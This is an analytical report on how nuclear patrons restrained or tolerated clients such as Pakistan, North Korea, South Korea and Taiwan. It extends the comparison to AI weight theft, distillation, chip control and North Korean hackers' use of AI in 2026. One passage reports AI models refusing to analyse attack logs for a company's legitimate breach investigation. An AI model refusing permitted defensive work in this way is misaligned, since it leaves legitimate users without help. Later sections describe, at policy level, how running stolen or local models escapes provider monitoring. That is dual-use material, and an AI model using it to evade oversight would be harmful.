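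China knew about the weapons programme from 2003 at the latest, and it could have done North Korea great harm in response. It is uncertain whether this would have made Kim Jong Il or his son disarm, and China had serious reasons not to try. But those reasons do not explain why it was so lax about missile parts. China could have questioned the truck sale, or shut down the buyers and front companies that North Korea runs on Chinese soil, without risking a collapse or a flood of refugees. Yet in July 2024 the US Treasury was still sanctioning a China-based network for buying missile parts for North Korea, according to the Congressional Research Service. China probably could not have stopped the programme this way, but it could have slowed it at little risk and chose not to.

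### What China and Russia now say about denuclearisation

For years China listed a Korean Peninsula without nuclear weapons among its official goals. Its latest white paper on arms control policy, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (State Council Information Office, November 2025), discusses the peninsula but does not mention denuclearisation. In it, China describes its stance on the peninsula as impartial, supports a political solution, and asks "relevant parties" to give up "aggressive deterrence and coercion", which is mainly a criticism of the United States. The same paper welcomes Mongolia's nuclear-weapon-free status and supports nuclear-weapon-free zones in South-East Asia and the Middle East. Arms Control Today's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* pointed out the omission, and noted that Xi had also not mentioned denuclearisation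 when he met Kim in September 2025.

China has apparently taken a different line in talks with Washington. According to The Korea Times' *US State Dep't repeats Trump, Xi's shared goal of denuclearizing N. Korea* (2026), the State Department said that Trump and Xi had reaffirmed their commitment to denuclearising North Korea at their Beijing summit in May 2026. ABC News' *Chinese President Xi's silence on nuclear arms is a gift* (2026) reported that Chinese and North Korean state media wrote thousands of words about Xi's June visit to Pyongyang without mentioning the North's nuclear weapons. China was silent about the weapons again in December, when Kim made the first state visit to China by a North Korean leader in 44 years.

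South Korea's government disagrees with observers who think this silence amounts to acceptance. *China does not recognize North Korea as nuclear power* (Yi, 2026) quotes a senior official in the South Korean president's office, who said that China had never used words recognising North Korea as a nuclear-weapon state. He thought that doing so would hurt China's interests. He also cited a joint declaration of November 2026, in which China, Russia and the United States affirmed their commitment to preventing nuclear proliferation. China separately said that Xi had called for adherence to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which North Korea can't be a recognised nuclear power.

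The South Korean official's reading is fair on formal recognition, though his government would prefer it to be true. Recognition would make little practical difference to Kim, who already has the weapons. He has more reason to care whether China will press him to give them up, and there is little sign that it will. Chen (2026), in *Has Beijing given up on a nuclear weapon-free Korean peninsula?*, reports that China is downplaying the issue because pressure would probably only sour relations. The official conceded that silence could look like connivance, and said Seoul kept raising the matter with Beijing.

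Russia has been more open about its change of policy. It voted for the sanctions of 2006 to 2017, but in March 2024, when it was buying North Korean shells, it vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that had investigated the timber trucks. That September its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, called North Korea's denuclearisation a "closed issue". The declaration of November 2026 commits Russia to preventing proliferation in general, which is compatible with accepting the weapons North Korea already has.

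China's trade policy may soon show more about its position on a nuclear-armed North Korea than its statements do. In December, Xi promised Kim closer economic cooperation. Yun Sun, who directs the China programme at the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, pointed out that UN sanctions restrict much of the cooperation Kim wants, and called this "the real test". So far China has not expanded cooperation much. Choi Eun-ju of South Korea's Sejong Institute, who visited the Chinese border towns in September, thought Kim would have been dissatisfied with how little trade had grown since June.

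## Why patrons stop some clients and not others

The United States stopped two of its clients, South Korea and Taiwan, from getting the bomb. Anyone who studies only Pakistan and North Korea, which attract attention because they got it, will conclude that patrons rarely stop their clients. South Korea and Taiwan both relied on the United States for defence, tried to acquire the means of making plutonium, and denied wanting a weapon.

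### South Korea, 1974 to 1981

Park Chung-hee, South Korea's military ruler, began a secret weapons effort called the 890 Project in the early 1970s. Burr (2017), in *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I*, cites research by Se Young Jang that traces Park's move largely to President Nixon's 1970 decision to withdraw 20,000 of the 63,000 American troops in the country. Park feared that Washington would abandon South Korea if wider American interests required it.

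In July 1974 the US embassy reported a "visceral feeling" that senior South Korean defence planners wanted to be able to make nuclear weapons. By November, officials had told Secretary of State Henry Kissinger that Park had ordered his scientists to build bombs by 1977. South Korea was also negotiating to buy a French reprocessing plant, which could extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. The officials thought South Korea might have a weapon by 1980, while an intelligence study two months later estimated that it could take up to ten years. On either estimate, Washington had found the programme before South Korea could make any bomb fuel.

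The Americans began with the suppliers. Canada, which was selling South Korea a power reactor, pressed South Korea to ratify the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it did in April 1975. A French official said that reprocessing plants made little money, and that France would not object if South Korea cancelled its order and compensated the French company.

Seoul refused that September. Its acting foreign minister said the plant was for research and that Japan was doing the same thing. In October South Korea's ambassador argued that the plant was too small to make material for weapons. Deputy Secretary of State Robert Ingersoll replied that it could produce 20 kg of plutonium a year, enough for about three bombs like the one dropped on Nagasaki. The ambassador called this point "devastating" and conceded that his government might have to cancel.

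Washington could also threaten South Korea's electricity supply. In a memorandum published by the National Security Archive, officials proposed warning Seoul that it would lose $249 million in American credits for the Kori-2 power reactor and put future nuclear cooperation at risk. The threat was credible because congressional committees had already signalled that they were unlikely to approve the credits unless South Korea cancelled the reprocessing plant.

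South Korea gave up the French plant in January 1976. *Falling-out of Nuclear Suppliers* reports that Park's government had been willing to do so earlier but held out for compensation. History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions* recounts that Kissinger agreed with Canada's foreign minister that the allies had delivered a "knockout blow". But Park's efforts ran from 1972 to 1978, according to Hayes and Moon's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*. His successor Chun Doo-hwan, who seized power in 1980 and needed American support, scrapped what was left. In 1981 the Reagan administration promised to maintain troop levels if Chun moved nuclear research to civilian work, according to The Diplomat's *South Korea's First Attempt at Going Nuclear* (2023).

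### Taiwan, 1966 to 1988

Taiwan was much harder to stop. US officials knew of its apparent weapons effort by June 1966, less than two years after China's first nuclear test, according to Thinking Taiwan's *Taiwan's Nuclear History*. Taiwan then bought a research reactor from Canada, the same model India used to make plutonium for its 1974 test. In 1972 the CIA estimated that the reactor could produce enough plutonium for two weapons a year. But Taiwan still needed a way to separate the plutonium from the used fuel, and US officials repeatedly caught it looking for one. Most of the details come from Burr (2007), *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s*.

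| Year | What the United States found | What Taiwan conceded |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 | Talks with Belgian and French companies about a reprocessing plant | Said it had "definitely dropped" the idea |
| 1976 | A secret attempt to acquire reprocessing technology | Promised to stop all activity related to reprocessing |
| 1977 | More contact with a reprocessing supplier, and an exit from the reactor's fuel pond that safeguards did not cover | Suspended the reactor, closed a laboratory that could separate small amounts of plutonium, and accepted limits on research |
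| 1978 | Signs of secret work on uranium enrichment | Denied the work, and promised more explicitly not to develop nuclear weapons |
| 1988 | A secret plutonium plant under construction | Gave up the plant and shut the reactor permanently |

The main American threat in the 1970s was to Taiwan's civilian nuclear power industry. American experts warned in 1973 that nuclear cooperation was at risk, and a 1978 US law provided for suspending nuclear exports to any country that violated safeguards. American demands became very intrusive. In 1977 Washington asked Taiwan to hand over all its plutonium and avoid any research the United States judged useful for a bomb. Taiwan's leader, Chiang Ching-kuo, complained the next year that Washington was treating his country "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate".

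Even so, Taiwan resumed the work in the 1980s. In 1985 General Hau Pei-tsun ordered its nuclear institute to become able to produce weapons within three to six months of a decision to build them, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Weapons Program*. By then the CIA had an informant at the institute, Colonel Chang Hsien-yi. The agency moved him to the United States in January 1988 (Cheung, 2025, *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons*). The Reagan administration then used his evidence to press Taiwan's new president, Lee Teng-hui, to end the programme. American specialists oversaw the removal of the reactor's used fuel and heavy water, and workers filled the unfinished plutonium plant with concrete. In March the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) reported that construction had stopped, though Taiwan still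 denied planning to make nuclear weapons.

Washington had an unusually strong reason to keep pressing Taiwan. It was building a relationship with Beijing for most of this period, and a Taiwanese bomb could have wrecked that relationship or started a war. Pressing Taiwan therefore protected the most important American policy in the region, whereas pressing Pakistan over its bomb in the 1980s could have damaged the most important American policy there.

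### Narang's decision tree

In *Seeking the Bomb*, Vipin Narang tries to predict how a state will pursue nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy* (Shaw 2022) describes Narang's theory as a sequence of questions.

1. **Does the state face an acute security threat?** If not, it may develop useful civilian technology without deciding to build a weapon. Narang calls this technical hedging.
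2. **Has a great power formally guaranteed its security?** If so, it prepares to build a bomb quickly in case the guarantee fails. This is insurance hedging, and Japan is an example.
3. **Is there a domestic political consensus for building the bomb?** If not, the state stops short of a decision, as Sweden and Switzerland did. This is hard hedging.
4. **Could other countries stop it by military or economic means?** If not, it builds openly and as fast as it can.
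5. **Will a major power shelter it?** If so, it chooses sheltered pursuit. If not, it has to hide.

States sheltered by a great power have succeeded far more often than states that tried to build the bomb in secret. According to Switzer (2024), in *Seeking The Bomb*, Narang counts ten states that tried in secret, and only South Africa succeeded. All three states he classes as sheltered (Israel, Pakistan and North Korea) built the bomb.

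Narang explains the shelter by reverse leverage, the influence a client has over a patron that needs something from it. In Switzer's account, the United States tolerated Israel's bomb because it wanted access to the Middle East, and Pakistan's because it needed Pakistan for the war in Afghanistan. China accepted North Korea's bomb because North Korea kept American and South Korean forces at bay. A client can also use reverse leverage to get something less than its own bomb. The United States wanted to control escalation in Europe, and West Germany used this to get American nuclear weapons on loan.

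Switzer objects that the theory is partly circular. Narang begins with states that have already decided to pursue nuclear weapons, presumably because they feel threatened, then asks whether they face a threat.

The question about shelter has a similar problem. Shaw quotes Narang's condition that the client be useful to a major power for reasons that "override nonproliferation concerns". If our only evidence that those concerns were overridden is that the patron did nothing, the theory merely redescribes the patron's inaction, so we need to measure the client's usefulness separately. That is fairly easy for Pakistan, because Soviet troops entered and left Afghanistan on known dates. It is harder for North Korea, whose value to China depends largely on what Beijing fears would happen if the country collapsed. The three-for-three success rate is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a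 client whose patron withdrew its shelter halfway through might be counted among the failed hiders.

Switzer also thinks that Narang puts too much weight on signed treaties, because a client's behaviour depends on whether it believes its protector will fight. The cases of South Korea and Taiwan support this criticism. Both had defence treaties with the United States when they began their programmes, so by Narang's second question they should have chosen insurance hedging. Instead they hid their work. When Nixon withdrew the troops, Park lost confidence in his treaty even though it remained in force.

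Shaw adds that Narang studied only states that had considered the bomb, so his theory doesn't explain why most countries never did. Switzer seems right that the tree is a useful rule of thumb but not a model that researchers can test statistically.

### Threatening to withdraw protection

In *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, Gerzhoy (2015) argues from West Germany's pursuit of the bomb between 1954 and 1969 that a patron may have to threaten to abandon a client if it goes ahead, as well as promise to protect it. Many scholars expect a patron to prevent proliferation by promising protection, since a client that feels safe has less need of its own bomb.

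A patron's threat to leave if its client builds a bomb gives the client a reason to stop, provided the client believes that obedience will keep the patron there. If the patron is leaving anyway, the client has more reason to build one. Fear of abandonment helped start South Korea's programme, but Nixon had not made his withdrawal depend on Park's nuclear plans. The 1981 understanding with Chun did link troop levels to nuclear restraint.

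Taiwan's experience fits this distinction, though not perfectly. The United States broke off formal relations with Taiwan in 1979, and their defence treaty expired soon afterwards. In a cable that January, the US embassy described a senior Taiwanese official who had argued for nuclear weapons at a defence symposium. General Hau gave his order six years later. But Taiwan had been working towards a bomb since the 1960s, so abandonment can't be the only reason it wanted one.

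In 1988 Taiwan gave in to US pressure to end its nuclear weapons programme, even though the United States no longer had a defence treaty it could threaten to end. The Institute for Science and International Security attributes this to Taiwan's broader dependence on the United States, which could cut off its reactor fuel and imports for its military and civilian industries. China was still a serious threat to Taiwan when the programme ended, so the United States did not have to solve its client's security problem first.

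It is less clear how far Washington threatened South Korea's security. The proposed warning about Kori-2 threatened the country's electricity supply rather than its defence. But records of some important meetings were still secret when Burr published his collection, so it may understate how far American officials called the alliance into question.

### Sanctions that deter before anyone imposes them

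Economic sanctions have a poor record against nuclear programmes already under way. In *Stopping the Bomb*, Nicholas Miller found that they succeeded in only three of 22 cases. His explanation, which Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019) debated, is that sanctions are effective mainly as a threat, before anyone imposes them.

One of the reviewers, Matthew Fuhrmann, compares this to speeding fines. Drivers who slow down because they fear a fine never receive one, so counting fines misses the law's main effect. Similarly, governments that expect severe sanctions may never start a weapons programme. Those that start anyway tend to be the most determined, so they are the least likely to give up once sanctioned.

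Miller argues that the threat of sanctions deters a client only if the client believes it and depends heavily on the United States. He thinks American threats became credible after Congress passed laws in the mid-1970s that required sanctions. South Korea and Taiwan started their programmes before those laws, when they had little reason to expect sanctions. This would explain why later pressure worked on them, although it failed against most other countries that had already started programmes.

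Pakistan never met both of Miller's conditions for long. When Washington carried out its threat in 1979, Pakistan had less aid to lose, and by the time the aid had grown, Pakistan had learned to doubt American threats. Andrew Coe, another reviewer, argues that rewards did not restrain Pakistan because it expected to get them whether or not it stopped. General Zia had good reason to expect this, since he got his radar warning receiver shortly after he denied everything.

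The main problem with Miller's account is that several things changed at once. Fuhrmann points out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, so some of what Miller credits to American laws may be due to the treaty. Julia Macdonald notes that supplier governments also began restricting exports in the mid-1970s. In South Korea, all these pressures came together within about a year. France told the Americans that it was negotiating to sell a reprocessing plant to Pakistan as well. But Pakistan also had Khan's centrifuge designs and bought parts from dozens of companies, so no single seller could end its programme by cancelling a contract.

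### Cooperation between rival patrons

Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the United States and the Soviet Union both opposed proliferation, even by their friends, because they were better off if both refused to allow it. If the United States had let its allies build nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union could have responded by letting its own allies do the same. Neither would have gained much of an advantage, but both would have lost influence over allies that could then defend themselves.

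Each superpower would still be tempted to make exceptions for its own friends while the other enforced the rule against proliferation. Coe and Vaynman argue that the superpowers had to work together to avoid being exploited in this way and to share the burden of enforcement. That burden was manageable because most countries joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty willingly, preferring a world with few nuclear powers to one with many, so only a handful had to be policed.

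American officials did reason like this about South Korea. *Memorandum From Jan Lodal and David Elliott* warned Kissinger that if the South built a reprocessing plant, North Korea would press its own allies for a similar capability. China and the Soviet Union might also see a threat to their territory.

Leopoldo Nuti doubts that worries about newly armed allies caused this cooperation. Writing in the same review forum as Maddux and Macdonald, he argues that Moscow was mainly concerned about West Germany. He also thinks that once each superpower could devastate the other, they had a broader interest in stabilising Europe. Both motives could lead to the same policy, so we cannot tell from the cooperation alone which mattered more.

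Coe and Vaynman explain the rule better than exceptions such as Pakistan. Their model has two superpowers, but Pakistan was also getting help from China, a third nuclear power. Moscow and Washington were on opposite sides in Afghanistan, so neither could expect much help from the other in restraining Zia.

Other rivals have sometimes cooperated too. The Institute for Science and International Security reports that the United States and China shared limited information about Taiwan's nuclear work. Both wanted to prevent a Taiwanese bomb, and neither had to give up a valuable partner to do it.

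### When pressing a client becomes worthwhile

These explanations can be combined in a simple rule. A patron presses its client when

*chance that pressure works × harm avoided if it works > cost of pressing*

All the figures below are invented. They put the harm from the client's bomb at 100 units and measure costs in the same units.

| Invented situation | Chance that pressure works | Expected harm avoided | Cost of pressing | Does the patron act? |
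|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programme caught early, client not badly needed | 70% | 70 | 20 | Yes |
| Programme advanced, client needed for a war | 40% | 40 | 60 | No |
| Bomb almost finished, war over | 10% | 10 | 5 | Yes |
| War still on, but the patron only delays some aid | 15% | 15 | 10 | Yes |

During the war, pressure would avoid 40 units of expected harm but cause 60, so the patron waits. By the time the war ends, pressure would cause only 5 units of harm, but the client has nearly finished its bomb and the chance of success is only 10%, a quarter of what it was. The patron now acts. Both choices are sensible, but the client probably still gets its bomb.

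This resembles American policy towards Pakistan. Pakistan kept its American aid in 1987, when Soviet troops were still in Afghanistan, and lost it in 1990. By then the troops had gone, but Pakistan's bomb programme was harder to stop. The comparison is inexact because the Pressler amendment had no waiver, so the 1990 cutoff was not entirely the president's decision.

The last row in the table resembles Kenneth Adelman's proposal to delay the aid decisions by two months. With the numbers in that row, a delay would have been worth trying, even during the war. The Reagan administration rejected the proposal, so officials may have thought that even a short delay would upset Pakistan badly, or that it would achieve nothing. We can't tell which from the formula. No government publishes its estimates of the formula's inputs, and with suitable numbers the formula can justify almost any decision after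 the fact.

The formula does help explain why reverse leverage is so powerful. A patron that badly needs its client has more to lose by pressing it. If the client knows how much it is needed, it will doubt the patron's threats, so pressure is less likely to work. The client also has a reason to hurry, because its protection may end with the war.

### The cases compared

The table lists the cases with reasonably clear dates. It includes Israel because Narang counts it as sheltered, although Rabinowitz and Miller argue that Washington tried to restrain it.

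| Patron and client | First knowledge | First serious penalty | Stage of the programme at the penalty | What the patron needed from the client | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Israel | By 1963 | None | Not applicable | Access to the Middle East | Built the bomb in the 1960s |
| United States, South Korea | 1974 | Threat to reactor credits, 1975–76 | Negotiating to buy a reprocessing plant | A stable ally facing North Korea | Cancelled the plant in 1976 and ended the programme by 1981 |
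| United States, Taiwan (1970s) | 1966 | Forced suspension of the reactor, 1977 | Reactor running, but no large plant to separate plutonium | Little | Stopped temporarily |
| United States, Taiwan (1980s) | By 1987, through an informant | Forced closure, 1988 | Separation plant under construction | Little | Ended the programme |
| United States, Pakistan (bomb) | By the late 1970s | Sanctions in 1977–78 and an aid cut-off in 1979, reversed in 1981. Aid stopped again in 1990 | Enriching uranium in 1979, probably able to build a bomb by 1990 | Little in early 1979, then a supply route to the Afghan resistance | Tested in 1998 |
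| United States, Pakistan (Khan's exports) | Suspicions in the early 1990s, better evidence from 2000 | None against the state | Not applicable | Help against al-Qaeda after 2001 | Network broken up in 2003–04, and Khan pardoned |
| China, North Korea | By 2003 | UN sanctions in 2006, strictly enforced only in 2017 | First test in 2006, long-range missiles by 2017 | A buffer state that did not collapse | Kept its weapons |

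No patron in these cases imposed a heavy and lasting penalty on a client while it urgently needed that client's help. China came closest in 2017, when it still feared a North Korean collapse, but it began easing the pressure the next year.

The table can't show whether need was the cause. Washington needed South Korea and Taiwan less urgently than it needed wartime Pakistan, but they also depended more on the United States, and Washington pressed them before they could make bomb fuel in quantity. Any of these differences might explain why they gave in. The seven rows are also not independent tests, because they cover only five clients and two patrons, with Pakistan and Taiwan each appearing twice.

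The known cases probably make patrons look more tolerant than they are. Washington pressed South Korea and Taiwan largely in secret, and many of the documents became public 30 or 40 years later. Other patrons may have stopped clients so early and quietly that nobody outside government knows. A failure to stop a client is much harder to hide, because it can end in a nuclear test.

The cases support a rough expectation that a patron will delay or soften its penalties while it badly needs a client, but there are too few of them to support a numerical probability. A single well-documented exception would weaken the pattern considerably.

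## How a stolen AI model differs from a stolen bomb design

Someone who steals a bomb design still has to build the bomb, whereas the weights of an AI model are already the finished product. The developer has already done the expensive part, which is training. Stolen weights are therefore closer to bomb fuel than to a blueprint, and the thief can copy them for almost nothing. Running the model still takes powerful computers, but these are on general sale.

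Washington stopped South Korea's nuclear weapons programme in the 1970s partly because it found the programme years before South Korea could have made any plutonium. With a stolen model, a patron might not have even a few months to act before its partner could use it.

### Copying a model and putting it to use

An AI model's weights are made up of numbers called parameters. A trillion parameters take up about one terabyte if each fills one byte, which fits on a portable drive and takes just over two hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Bomb designs were also easy to copy. Libya received its set on paper in two plastic bags, and Khan's associates kept other designs on computers. But Libya could not build a bomb from its papers because it had no bomb fuel, whereas a copied model works as well as the original on any suitable machine.

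AI models are easy to copy, which makes a patron's job harder, mainly because anyone who has the weights can pass them on immediately. Khan's first known sale of centrifuge technology came 12 years after he left the Netherlands with the blueprints, and by then he had a network of suppliers. A client that stole a model could give it to another state the same day, without any suppliers.

The time from theft to use is also much shorter for an AI model. Pakistan first enriched uranium more than two years after Khan left the Netherlands, and took several more years to make enough for a weapon. Iran took 12 years just to get uranium into a centrifuge. Engineers who already had the right computers could probably get a stolen model running in days or weeks, or perhaps months if they had to rewrite the developer's software for running it. A client could be using the model before the end of a two-month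 aid delay like the one Adelman proposed for Pakistan, so a patron would do better to prevent the theft than to punish it.

Even after a client gets a stolen model running, hackers still have to build tools around it, and scientists have to test its output. A patron that missed the theft might therefore have time to limit what the client did with the model.

### Chips and centrifuges

To run a model at a useful speed, AI chips must hold its weights in their own fast memory. The memory required is roughly the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes per parameter. Operators can compress each parameter to half a byte, usually with some loss of quality.

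Nvidia's H200, a widely used data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a standard server with eight of them has 1,128 gigabytes. This gives the following minimums:

| Parameters | Bytes per parameter | Memory for the weights | Smallest suitable hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | 0.5 | 15 GB | One gaming graphics card with 24 GB |
| 1 trillion | 1 | 1,000 GB | One server with eight H200s |
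| 5 trillion | 1 | 5,000 GB | Five such servers |

In practice, operators need somewhat more, because the chips also have to store the text they are working on. The middle row matches Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025 for anyone to download. The last row is hypothetical, since the leading American developers do not publish the sizes of their best models.

One eight-chip server can run an entire model, whereas one centrifuge is almost useless for making bomb fuel. The server costs a few hundred thousand dollars and draws about 10 kilowatts, roughly as much as four electric ovens. A state that can build a hall of 2,000 centrifuges can afford several of these servers.

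Chips become a bottleneck when a state wants to run many copies of a model at once. Suppose, for illustration, that one server can handle 50 tasks at a time. Running 10,000 AI agents would then take 200 servers with 1,600 chips, about 2 megawatts of power, and tens of millions of dollars. A patron that restricted a client's chip supply could therefore limit how much the client got out of a stolen model, but probably could not stop the client from using it at all.

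In one respect, chips are easier to control than centrifuges. North Korea learned to make centrifuges, but it has no realistic prospect of making anything like an H200. Only a few companies can manufacture such chips, whereas centrifuge parts came from dozens of workshops, many of which did not know what they were making. A client will therefore depend on foreign chip suppliers for a long time.

Chips are much harder to control after they leave the factory. They are ordinary commercial goods that companies buy in huge numbers for purposes unrelated to weapons. Khan's network had to have parts made to its own drawings, and a suspicious manufacturer might have asked what they were for. A chip smuggler can buy a standard product and lie about who will use it, much as North Korea did when it claimed that the Chinese vehicles it bought to launch missiles were for hauling timber.

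A client can also rent chips remotely, which nobody could do with a centrifuge. At an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour, an eight-chip server would cost $576 a day. The client could rent through a front company in a third country, and no goods would pass through customs.

But renting might help a patron that wanted to act. If the servers are on its own territory, the patron can order the company that runs them to close the account, instead of threatening the client and hoping the client believes it. The patron would first need to find out who the customer really was, and a company that rents out computers may know little beyond who pays the bill.

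### What a patron could see

Nuclear programmes leave physical traces. Centrifuge plants need buildings, cargo planes fly unusual routes, and seismometers detect underground tests. A few servers running a stolen AI model in an office basement leave nothing a satellite could spot. A very large data centre would be easier to find, but its owner could be using it for almost anything.

A stolen model may still leave digital traces. The victim's records might show that someone had copied it, or its developers might recognise its style of answering if they saw enough of its output. China and Russia may be better able than most governments to detect a model being transferred to North Korea, since the country's internet connections run through their territory. But heavy encrypted traffic could also have an innocent cause, such as film downloads.

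A stolen AI model leaves few traces, which makes it harder for a patron to police its partner and gives an unwilling patron an excuse not to try. The International Court of Justice could infer that Albania knew about the mines in its waters because Albanian lookouts had watched that coast closely. It would be much harder to show that Chinese officials must have known what a North Korean company was running on a rented server.

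AI's many civilian uses also make limits harder to set. Reagan could set Pakistan a 5% limit on uranium enrichment that still allowed it to make reactor fuel. Nobody has a comparable limit for AI, because the same model can translate a contract, find a bug in a hospital's software and help someone exploit that bug.

A case from July 2026 shows how hard it is to separate good uses of AI from bad ones. James (2026) reports in *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, wanted help investigating a break-in to its systems. Anthropic's models refused to analyse the attack logs, so the company used GLM 5.2, a Chinese model. Hugging Face had a legitimate purpose, but its request evidently looked too much like an attacker's. A patron that tried to judge a client's use of AI from the outside would have far less information than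 those models did.

### How long a stolen model stays useful

China tested a bomb design in 1966 that Libya still wanted 35 years later. AI models become outdated much faster because developers release better ones every few months.

How much a stolen model's obsolescence matters depends on what the thief wants. Hackers benefit from having a better model than the people defending a network, so their advantage shrinks as the defenders get newer models and fix the flaws that the stolen one could find. But a model that can help a chemist solve a difficult problem today, such as how to make a weapon, will be just as helpful in ten years.

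Because a stolen AI model quickly becomes obsolete, a patron has less reason to confront a valuable client over the theft. The quarrel may last longer than the advantage the client gained, so the patron might reasonably decide to wait. But a client that wants to keep up would have to steal repeatedly, and each attempt would give others another chance to notice. Khan, by contrast, built most of his business on designs he took in the 1970s.

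A stolen model is much less likely to be recovered than the equipment in the nuclear cases. Libya gave up its centrifuge parts, and Taiwan gave up its plutonium plant. A client that stole a model could hand over a hard drive and keep a copy, and no inspection could prove that no copy remained. For example, after Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model in 2023, somebody posted the weights online within about a week, and Meta's takedown requests did not stop the copies from circulating.

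This makes pressure after the theft less useful. A patron could still ask its client to stop using the model, or cut off the client's supply of chips, but it could not make a convincing deal for the model's return because neither side could show that the deal had been kept.

### Four routes to a capable model

Besides stealing weights, a state that wants advanced AI can imitate a model, smuggle chips or download a model that its developer has published.

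| Route | What the client gets | What it still needs | Whose rules it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | A complete copy of a private model | Chips to run it | Criminal law in most countries |
| Imitation through outputs | A new model that behaves somewhat like the original | A model to start from, and chips for training | Usually the provider's terms of service |
| Chip smuggling | Computing power | A model | Export controls and sanctions |
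| Download of an open model | A complete copy of a published model | Chips to run it | Often nobody's, though licences and sanctions may apply |

In imitation, which developers call distillation, the imitator asks a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains another model on the answers. The imitator never sees the weights and usually ends up with a weaker model, but can save a lot of research. The February 2026 edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, a report by its threat intelligence group, covered the practice. According to iAfrica's *Google warns of rising AI use by state-backed hackers in late 2025*, Google had seen more such attempts, made through legitimate access to its models.

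Imitating a model from its answers is hard to police because each question may look like normal use, and the imitator may have paid for every answer. The provider can watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts, but a foreign government might see only a dispute between a company and its customer. A patron could agree that stealing weights is wrong much more easily than it could agree to a limit on questions.

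A client could also combine these routes. It could run a lawfully downloaded model on smuggled chips. Or it could use a stolen model's answers to train a smaller one that fits on the chips it has, then delete the stolen weights and keep much of the benefit.

### Why open models make theft less valuable

The gain from theft is the difference in value between the stolen model and the best one the client could get without stealing. Suppose a private model is worth 100 units to a hacking group and the best open model is worth 85. The group then gains only 15 units from theft, before subtracting the cost and risk of the operation. If there were no open models, it would gain the full 100.

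However, averages can hide differences in the capabilities that matter. If the missing 15 units include the ability to find serious flaws that nobody else has found, a state might take great risks to get it. An open model that is almost as good at writing emails and ordinary code would not be much of a substitute.

Stealing weights would also free the client from the provider's supervision. A company that runs its model on its own computers can watch for misuse and close accounts. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes how the company automatically disrupted a North Korean campaign to spread malware. It could not have done so if the hackers had been running the model themselves. But states can already run open models without supervision, so a state that mainly wants privacy has little reason to steal.

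Good open models therefore make a damaging theft less likely, but they also make it harder to say what a patron ought to stop. If North Korean hackers download a Chinese model and run it on a computer they bought in a shop, nobody has stolen anything. The Chinese developer hasn't singled out North Korea, so this isn't sponsorship in the way that China's gift of a bomb design to Pakistan was. China also couldn't withdraw the model from North Korea without somehow withdrawing it from everyone else.

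A client that did steal a model could use the same ambiguity as cover, saying that it had downloaded an open model and improved it. Outsiders would probably need the weights, or long access to the model, to prove otherwise. A patron that preferred not to know could accept this explanation, as the State Department accepted that China had sold North Korea only trucks.

Since March 2016, UN sanctions have required governments to refuse North Korea anything they judge could help its nuclear or missile programmes, which the UN had only urged them to do in 2013. This rule might reasonably cover a shipment of AI chips, but it is a poor fit for a free download of an AI model, because there is no sale to refuse.

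### How North Korea used AI in 2026

The most detailed evidence comes from a South Korean security company, Genians, which published its findings in August 2026. It studied a server used by Kimsuky, a hacking group that works for North Korea's military intelligence agency. The hackers used the server to control their attacks, develop malware, manage stolen data and experiment with AI. They left enough records for Genians to reconstruct some of what they did.

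Kimsuky had installed three free programs for running AI models on its own machines: Ollama, GPT4All and Msty. Ollama can run models published by Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, among others. Running a model locally kept the hackers' questions from passing through a foreign company. The hackers had also set up a feature that lets a model search a collection of documents before it answers. Genians thought the hackers might use it to find valuable information in stolen files.

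Kimsuky still seemed to be learning. It had saved Korean-language tutorials, including some on adding AI to software and transcribing recordings. Genians found no sign that it was training new models or adapting existing ones. But the group had also collected components for using graphics processors and building AI agents, which suggests it planned to do more with AI.

Genians sells software that detects such attacks, so it has an interest in making them sound alarming. But it based these findings on specific files, and it was careful to say what it had not found. Its evidence that the hackers were North Korean is fairly good. They repeatedly used North Korean spellings, and one computer listed its manufacturer as Arirang, a North Korean brand of phones and tablets. They also used Chinese-language office software, which is consistent with working from China but proves little, since anyone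 can install it.

The hackers had local models but also used ordinary commercial services. They translated questions into English and put them to ChatGPT, and they used Cursor, an American AI coding tool. This does not fit any of the four routes, because as customers they did not acquire a model. The providers could in principle have identified them and cut them off.

Other North Korean groups seem to be further along in using AI. Microsoft's October report, *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (2026), found widespread but uneven use. It ranked eight groups on a four-stage scale, which IntelFusions' *North Korea's hackers have woven AI into daily operations* (2026) summarises. Three groups had built AI into their whole way of working, and none was still at the experimental stage. The group Microsoft calls Emerald Sleet, which overlaps with Kimsuky, ranked lowest,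 so Genians may have studied one of the slower adopters.

Most of the uses sped up familiar crimes. In June, one group posed as recruiters from three fake companies within about a week. In August and September, another produced more than 100 documents designed to trick particular targets, sometimes dozens within minutes. Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (March 2026) described North Koreans using AI to invent identities and hold remote technology jobs under false names.

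In March Microsoft had seen only early experiments with AI agents that carry out several steps of an attack. By the autumn it had found two North Korean groups and four Chinese groups using ARTEX, a tool that automates parts of a break-in. ARTEX works with various language models, and its creator published it in July for anyone to use (Faisal, 2026, *Microsoft Says Chinese and North Korean State Hackers Are Now Running AI*). North Korean state hackers had therefore adopted a new AI capability within about three months of its release, without needing to steal it. Microsoft noted that ARTEX offered no new methods of attack, and in October it judged that people were still directing North Korea's operations.

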